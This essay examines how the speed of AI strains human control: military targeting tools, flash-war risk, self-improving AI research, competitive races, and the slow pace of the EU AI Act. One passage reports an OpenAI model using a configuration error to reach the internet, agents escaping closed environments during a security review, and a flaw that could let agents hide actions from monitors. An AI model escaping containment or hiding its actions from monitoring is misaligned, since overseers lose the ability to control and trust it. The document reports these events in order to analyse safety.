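In a statement last updated in October 2026, the Israeli army (IDF, 2024) calls reports that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts connect existing intelligence. Under its rules, an analyst must assess each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the finding, and a commander decides whether to strike.

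Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both accounts describe software that directs attention to possible targets and a person who approves them. They disagree about how much that person checked. The army's written rules cannot settle this, since the officers said their superiors had waived closer checks in practice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot settle it either without full access to the army's systems. The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's testimony, not a measured average.

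### A thousand targets in a day

In the war that the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. It suggests a weapon for each target and lets an officer order the strike from the same screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have managed before.

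That is one target every 86 seconds. The pace later fell. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He added that people would always make the final decisions.

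Many officers can work at once, so a strike every 86 seconds does not mean that each target got only 86 seconds of attention. Staff numbers better indicate how much attention was possible. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked for 24 hours on 1,000 targets, they would have 29 minutes of one person's time for each, while a team of 2,000 would have 48 hours. The campaign against Iran probably involved far more than 20 people, so the real figure is probably between the two.

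On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on land that was once part of a military compound. Counts of the dead range from 123 children to more than 170 people. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials described it to Bloomberg. Citing that account, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, and that some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven let staff do in minutes much of the work that had previously taken hours. No one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

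An analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The targeting staff therefore worked from older information than the analyst had, which was a failure of asynchrony. This mismatch had lasted for years, so haste did not create it, but more time might have helped someone notice it, since satellite images showed a playground and a separate entrance.

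None of these reports shows that AI chose the school by itself. Officials had earlier told The New York Times that human error was the likely cause. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a tool that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, so the software may also help catch errors that hurried people miss.

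Cooper's assurance and Palantir's reply both leave responsibility with the military staff. Sandberg described this predicament in 2018 with the example of a drone pilot. As the equipment gets faster, the pilot becomes the slowest part of the system and is blamed for delaying it. But acting responsibly takes time, and the pilot is also blamed if a strike turns out to be wrong. An Israeli commander complained in a 2021 book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and one of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine remembered superiors shouting for more targets. Superiors notice delays at once but may never learn that a target approved in haste was wrong.

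### The flash war argument

Lavender and Maven suggest targets to people. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, considered machines that could respond to an attack by themselves. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he warned that they could cause a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash.

He argues that each side will be tempted to let its machines respond immediately, because the side that waits for a person to decide may lose. Each side also keeps its software secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' machines will interact. If one machine mistakes a harmless movement for an attack and fires, the other side's machines may fire back, and the fighting could spread before leaders know it has started. Nobody has the power to halt both armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

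United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* describes how software could escalate a crisis without either side firing first. Suppose one country's software estimates a 70 per cent chance of aggression and puts its forces on a defensive footing. The other country's software may classify this as preparation for an attack and respond, which seems to confirm the original estimate. The essay recommends "deliberate friction", such as mandatory human checks before a system can escalate.

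Whether such a loop escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side answers with 1.25 times the force used against it, ten full exchanges multiply the force by about 87, whereas at 0.8 times they reduce it to about 1 per cent. At one exchange a day, leaders have more than a week to telephone each other and interrupt the loop, but at one a second they have only ten seconds. Ships and missiles take time to move, so exchanges this fast are more plausible between computer networks than between navies.

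No flash war has occurred. In a war game published in 2020 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This is weak evidence because the designers chose how the machines would behave, the players knew nobody would die, and a single game cannot show how likely such escalation is.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, an automated air defence system, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question the computer's output. These cases show that fast automated weapons can mistake friends for enemies, but they do not test the main part of Scharre's argument, because no opposing machines fired back.

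### Does faster analysis give leaders more time?

Supporters of military AI argue that faster analysis leaves people more time for judgement. CSIS claims that the Maven software can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous. It quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, the programme behind the software. He said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it.

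Suppose a team spends 97 of every 100 hours gathering data and three on analysis. If software gathers the data ten times as fast, that part takes 9.7 hours. Commanders can then have the team spend 90 hours on analysis, or keep the analysis at three hours and get through nearly eight times as many targets in the same total time. In Iran, the tenfold increase in strikes suggests that commanders used much of the saved time to attack more targets.

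The argument is stronger for nuclear warnings, because the enemy's missile sets the deadline. If software cut the four minutes of checking in the earlier example to one, the president would have 15 minutes to decide instead of 12. The extra time is useful only if the faster check is as reliable as the slower one.

### Arms control and its limits

Nuclear powers could impose a delay of hours or days before launch by taking missiles off high alert, for example by storing the warheads separately. Leaders would have more time to decide, and most false alarms would be discovered before the delay ended. The United States took its bombers off constant alert in 1991, but it and Russia still keep hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes.

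Opponents object that a country could secretly keep some missiles ready, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put warheads back on their missiles. Leaders could avoid such a race by keeping their missiles ready but giving up plans to launch on a warning alone. However, a rival could not verify that they had given up those plans.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding and does not specify how much time or independent information the person deciding should have. A president who had a few minutes to decide and relied entirely on an AI system's assessment would still comply with the statement.

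The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and substantially revised it in 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some types before development and again before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or set a minimum time for human judgement.

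In 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, refused to drop contract terms that restricted the model's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide AI for classified networks. One company's refusal therefore has limited effect while the military can turn to its competitors.

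Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. During one week in March 2026, the number of states willing to negotiate from a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the convention among these states, just over half of the convention's members. The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript.

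The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules, but any of the convention's 128 members could block them, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

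On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, because 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

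Palantir claims that the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. If that continued, Maven would have 16 times as many users at the end of the two-year talks as at the start. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the countries that make most of the weapons would probably not join.

Even a binding treaty might not cover Lavender or Maven. The treaty talks concern weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human oversight, and both programs formally leave the decision to a person, even if that person reviews the target only briefly.

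## AI systems that speed up AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to develop the next generation of AI. If better AI speeds up research, that generation arrives sooner and speeds up research again. Infections by the Slammer worm doubled at a steady pace until the worm clogged the networks, but the doubling time for AI capabilities could keep shrinking, and people would have less time to respond to each generation than to the one before.

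### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so he argued that the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs, the transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they last. Slow take-offs last decades or longer, medium ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. According to Sandberg, society can respond to a slow take-off with considered decisions, while events in a fast one move too quickly for human decisions to matter. In a medium take-off, there may be too little time for careful deliberation, but people can still carry out responses they planned in advance.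 For example, a government could order companies to stop training new models, but only if it already had the legal power to do so and knew which data centres to inspect.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change happening in a decade. At that pace, a law that took five years to pass would arrive after 50 years' worth of change at the old pace.

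### When each doubling takes less time

Good assumed that better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, works out under what conditions they would. It assumes that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of computer chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data.

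In one example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder because the easiest ideas are gone. If it takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

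More generally, let r be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. For quality to double once, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the software is now twice as good, so the AI researchers do twice as much work a month. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

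times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the table gives the length of the next four, in months:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Third | 8.5 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 10.1 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6 | 2.4 |

With r at 1.5, the doublings take no more than about 29 months in total, however many there are. The first ten, which make the software about 1,000 times better, take 26 months, and the next ten take less than three. No real software can improve without limit, so r would have to fall at some point. How far the explosion went would depend on how much room for improvement was left. Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

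Progress can also be fast while it is slowing down. If r were 0.7 but the first doubling took only a month, the software would still become about 30 times better within a year.

The best evidence on r comes from the research group Epoch, which compared growth in the number of researchers with improvement in their algorithms. For image recognition, it estimated r at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. But the researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments, which probably made their work look more productive than it would be with a fixed number of chips. Forethought therefore lowers its range for r to between 0.5 and 2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 30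 per cent less time. It is still unclear whether r is above or below 1.

### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole task speeds up when only part of it does. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for programming and analysis and 10 for waiting while a model trains. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast, it takes 0.9 days. The project then takes 10.9 days, so it is only about nine times as fast. Even if the programming and analysis took no time at all, the project would be only ten times as fast.

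Forethought points out that people would move to the tasks AI could not do. If AI took over 95 per cent of the tasks, researchers could concentrate on the remaining 5 per cent, which would get 20 times as much human effort as today. This would help with work that many people can do in parallel, such as checking the results of different experiments, but adding people would not make a training run finish sooner.

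Training the most powerful models can take months. Better software could shorten this, but companies would have to forgo some of the capability they could otherwise gain. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Experiments would also need less computing power, and small ones can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

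However, some software improvements may help only large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses research from 2025 which found that past algorithmic improvements had helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could keep inventing better algorithms without making their models any more capable.

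Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one, the total cost can never fall by more than half. AI would probably help most with changes that are cheap to test, such as making a program run faster, and less with inventing a new design for the whole model, which takes an expensive training run to test.

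Much of life outside AI companies would not speed up either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* summarises Anthropic's examples: even a self-improving AI could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows one. These limits would slow the changes that most people notice. They would also slow the correction of mistakes, since elections are one of the main ways people change how a technology is governed.

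### How much AI speeds up research now

Outsiders can test how well a model does research tasks, but not how much it helps the company that built it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges this limit of public tests. In one public test, AI systems went from reproducing the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers to nearly all of them within 15 months, but few research projects consist of rerunning existing code. The most relevant figures therefore come from the AI companies.

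Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. By a rough application of Amdahl's law, research would be about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, since its share takes some time too.

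Cunningham and colleagues give several other self-reported figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. That month, Claude made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used by AI programming tools had grown 100-fold in six months, but this growth is hard to interpret without knowing the initial share.

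People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic.

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, without more people or chips. They measure a model's ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

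1. Both the efficiency of AI software and the effort that goes into research have been tripling each year. This implies an r of about 1, exactly on the borderline.
2. Doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.
3. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points have to at least double the effective research effort. That works out at roughly 15 per cent more research for each point.

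Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI did not help researchers at all then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency would increase research by a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, and they think even 9 per cent is probably too high. If the gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4 per cent.

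But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the effect has almost certainly grown over that range. If nearly all the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and describe their calculation as very rough. To improve it, they ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

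Forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median for forecasters with strong track records was 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are partly compatible, because an AI system might be able to build its successor but not much faster than people could.

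### Does speed by itself remove control?

Most arguments about dangerous AI depend on what the AI wants or what someone uses it for. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) describes one that does not. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
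2. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change gives them less control.
3. Events could become so fast that people have almost no meaningful part in them.
4. If people do not keep choosing the direction of the future, it will probably turn out badly by their standards.

AI Impacts compares this to a car, which travels some distance before the driver touches the brake, however good the brakes are. It also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who says that in a rapid take-off little time would pass between the first serious warning signs and the arrival of highly capable AI, so researchers and governments would have little chance to act on what they had learned.

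The last step of the argument is the weakest. AI Impacts notes that deliberate steering may not have had much to do with civilisation's survival so far, which is hard to test with only one history to study. The argument also seems to apply to many other technologies, and it does not help identify the dangerous ones. Human extinction would be so extraordinary that predicting it requires strong evidence, and an argument about speed alone supports predictions of smaller disasters much better.

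AI also speeds up the detection of problems and the response to them, which is the main objection to the second step. But Amdahl's law applies to responses too. Suppose a government takes ten weeks to deal with a new danger, four to investigate and six to agree on what to do. AI that investigates ten times as fast cuts the total to 6.4 weeks. If AI also makes the danger double every five weeks instead of every ten, the danger grows by a factor of about 2.4 before the response takes effect, compared with 2 without AI, even though the response is faster.

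It could do better by letting AI decide as well, but then people would play little part in the response, as predicted in the third step. That may be acceptable when people have set narrow limits in advance, as with a cap on a stockbroker's exposure. Such limits are much harder to write for an unfamiliar danger.

### Why competitors cut corners

A company that finds progress too fast could slow down alone, but its rivals might overtake it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Safety work slows a team down, and a winner that has done too little of it may cause a disaster for everyone.

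In a simple example of this mechanism, two teams race to build an AI. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of full precautions that the winner takes. The leading team's head start is a fifth of the progress it would lose by taking full precautions. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

If the leader takes full precautions, the second team can overtake it by taking just under 80 per cent of them. This gives the second team an expected value of almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lets the leader win, so it takes fewer precautions. The leader then has to cut its own precautions to 40 per cent before the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking it. At that level, the second team would have to go below 20 per cent to win, and its expected value would be no higher than the 0.2 it gets from losing. The leader therefore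 wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred a safe victory by either side.

If each team instead values the other's safe victory at 0.8, the second team gains nothing by cutting corners, and the leader can take full precautions. A larger lead also reduces the danger. In this model, a race is most dangerous when the teams are close and each would hate to see the other win.

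Sandberg also highlights the model's finding that the risk increases when teams have public information about one another's progress. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. This complicates the case for making AI companies more open. Forethought argues, however, that companies would find it easier to agree on limits if each could be sure the others were not secretly pulling ahead. The two views are compatible if companies reveal their precautions as well as their progress, since a team that can see its rival's precautions has less reason to suspect it of skipping them.

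The model has a single winner and a single disaster, so it leaves out smaller accidents. A real company that causes one may face lawsuits, new laws or the loss of its customers. These risks give companies a reason to be careful even in a close race.

### Pauses and agreements to slow down

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use without its monitors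 noticing. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, the 11-day pause amounted to about 6 per cent of a doubling. OpenAI therefore lost little progress, and the pause led to repairs. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when the repairs were good enough, and it did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October.

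The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but the groups had not verified this.

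Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could notice trouble much sooner than outsiders who wait for a report, but the rest of the response would be no faster unless someone also had the power to act on their findings. Industry coordination would address the race directly, but a company that stayed out of the agreement could use the time to catch up.

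In June, Anthropic had already argued that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI so that society and safety research can keep up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This option is a pre-planned response, so it suits a medium take-off if governments and companies set it up beforehand.

Forethought suggests that companies agree not to let AI push software progress beyond a set pace, for example five times the recent one, unless they have specific protections in place, including strong security against theft and outside approval of major decisions. At five times the recent pace, software would double about every five weeks. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, progress reaches that pace after roughly 23 months, when less than six months remain before the doublings become, in theory, instantaneous. A threshold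 this high would leave very little time to respond, particularly if researchers needed several weeks of data to confirm that progress had crossed it.

Stopping the growth of computing power might not be enough either. Forethought expects that even if r were below 1, software alone could improve AI about as fast as today for a year or so after AI took over the research.

People might also tighten controls when progress seems too fast and relax them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed COVID lockdowns. Forethought mentions that this could lead to a fairly steady pace of progress. The feedback equation is some reason to doubt this, because corrections based on old measurements tend to make a system swing between extremes.

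### The case against slowing down

A pause delays the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. If AI could find a cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, a one-year delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths. If only careful companies paused, less careful ones could also take the lead, and in the race model a smaller lead means fewer precautions.

Sandberg gives a more general reason, taken from Bostrom, who distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries have nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from making a change, and more time to prepare reduces it. If advanced AI could help to end a state risk, delaying the AI would prolong that risk.

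Suppose the state risk is 0.5 per cent a year and building advanced AI today carries a one-off risk of 5 per cent. Waiting five years adds about 2.5 per cent of state risk. If researchers use those years to cut the risk from AI to 2 per cent, the total is about 4.5 per cent and the delay is worthwhile. If they cut it only to 3 per cent, the total is about 5.5 per cent and going ahead would have been safer. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a pause is worth much more if people use it to make AI safer.

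### Protective technology first

Bostrom's principle of differential technology development avoids some of this dispute. Governments and companies would develop technologies that reduce a danger before the ones that create it, rather than slowing everything down. Sandberg suggests applying this to speed by funding tools that help people follow and correct fast computers. He doubts that anyone could control the growth of technology in general, but thinks funding and research priorities can change the order in which technologies arrive.

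Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much the same principle by giving defenders a flaw-finding model first. But volunteers could not keep up with the repairs, which AI had sped up far less than finding flaws, and the protection depended on them. Something similar happened with a flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but did not release a new version at the time.

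It is also hard to develop only the protective uses of a technology. Agents helped OpenAI strengthen its closed environments by escaping from them, and a model trained to be better at finding such weaknesses would also be better at exploiting them. Tools for monitoring agents carry less of this risk, because a program that detects suspicious behaviour well is of limited use for breaking into systems. These tools still have to improve at least as fast as the agents they monitor.

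## The EU AI Act and the speed of lawmaking

The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and its main duties will not apply until more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed it. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The Act is a good test of this idea because it is a broad law for a fast-changing field, but about half of the delay came after legislators had finished writing it.

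### The law's timeline and the technology's

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set duties for high-risk uses. High-risk systems include programs that sort job applications or decide who gets a loan, and AI that performs safety functions in products such as lifts. Their makers must assess the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system.

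A model that can write essays, computer programs and medical advice has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. National governments had begun discussing such general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared, but the position they agreed a week after its release left most details for later. The European Parliament added specific duties for these models in June 2023, more than two years after the proposal.

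| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with rules for general-purpose models |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus overtakes GPT-4 on Epoch's Capabilities Index |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
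| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and lending |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products such as lifts |

The last deadline on the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) is 31 December 2030, for AI in large EU databases such as those used at borders.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead then changed 17 times by mid-2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change about 24 times in the 39 months the Act took to pass.

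This comparison is a little unfair to legislators, who do not need new rules each time one model edges past another. The lead can change often simply because several companies are close together. Growth in what the models can do is more relevant. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete would grow about tenfold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules on hiring and lending.

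The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk AI apply 79 months after they were proposed. Passing the law took 39 months, the Act gave companies another 24 to prepare, and an amendment in 2026 added 16 more. In a paper about robots, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues that a government has responded only when it does something substantive, such as changing an enforceable duty or starting a formal review. Statements and early consultations do not count. By that standard, the EU has yet to respond to most high-risk AI.

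### Where the time went

Negotiation took most of the 39 months. Parliament needed 26 months to agree on its position, while national governments needed 19 to agree on theirs, and the two sides then bargained for six more. Legal checks, translation and final votes filled most of the remaining seven. Software could speed up the translation, but legislators would still have to settle whether police should be allowed to use facial recognition in public, which was one of the hardest disputes.

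Drafting was slow partly because the subject changed. The 2021 text had reasonable categories for the AI products of the time, but Parliament had to create new ones for general-purpose models. Faster drafting in 2021 would not have helped, since nobody had yet seen how people would use ChatGPT.

The clearest delay was in technical standards. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, for example, and standards turn such requirements into tests a company can run. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many governments were also late in setting up the authorities that enforce the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites both delays as reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

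Lobbying affected the content of the rules as well as their timing. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had their own AI start-ups, pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Before the 2026 amendment, telecoms groups wanted the high-risk duties to start a year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Legislators chose those dates, but this does not prove that the lobbying worked, because the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates. Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay.

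Lawmakers chose to postpone the duties even though companies could have complied without the standards, at greater expense and with less certainty. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the standards, so that duties for uses such as hiring would begin six months after it confirmed that the standards or similar tools were ready. Parliament and the governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but don't bring the duties forward if the standards are finished early. If the standards are ready in mid-January 2027, the duties for these uses will begin that December, instead of in July as under the Commission's proposal.

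The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. Niestadt notes that the Commission did not do a separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. Such an assessment would normally weigh the savings against the harm that earlier protection might have prevented.

The postponement went from proposal to entry into force in 250 days, almost five times as fast as the Act. It took effect six days before the high-risk duties were due. The negotiators still missed a target in late April because they disagreed about which products the Act should cover, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In March 2026, national governments used the amendment to propose a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December, less than nine months later. The amendment was much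 simpler than the original Act, but it shows that European legislation can move quickly when most parties agree and a deadline is close.

Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a company sells even one unit before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years. The exemption is less useful to makers of fast-changing software, because a significant redesign ends it.

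### Three ideas about law and new technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a dilemma. A government can cheaply change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what effects the technology will have. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive. By the time scientists had established the harm from leaded petrol, for example, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around it.

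A faster parliament would still face this dilemma, because it would lack evidence in the early years. Sandberg therefore calls the dilemma partly cybernetic, a problem of control as well as of ethics. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that are easy to correct, so that early mistakes do less harm.

In 1985 the philosopher James Moor described a different problem, which he called a policy vacuum. Computers let people do new things that no rules cover. Often the concepts needed to write the rules are missing too. Before deciding who may copy a computer program, legislators had to decide whether a program was more like a book, an invention or an idea.

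The pacing problem, which the law professor Gary Marchant examined in a 2011 book, can arise even when a rule fits the technology at the time legislators pass it, because the technology then changes faster than they revise the rule. Quicker revision would help with this problem, but it would do little for Collingridge's dilemma, which takes evidence to resolve, or for a policy vacuum, which takes a first rule and sometimes a new concept.

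### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

All three ideas apply to the AI Act's threshold for training computation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

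The threshold filled a gap in the 2021 draft, which had no separate category for powerful models. Before setting it, legislators had to decide whether to regulate the models themselves or only the products that other companies build with them, and they chose to regulate both.

Collingridge's dilemma explains why lawmakers chose computing power as the measure. In 2023 nobody could reliably say which abilities would make a model dangerous, but a company could estimate how many operations training would take before it began. The second half of the dilemma, that change becomes difficult later, applies less well because the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Replacing computing power with another measure would be harder, because companies have built their compliance procedures around it.

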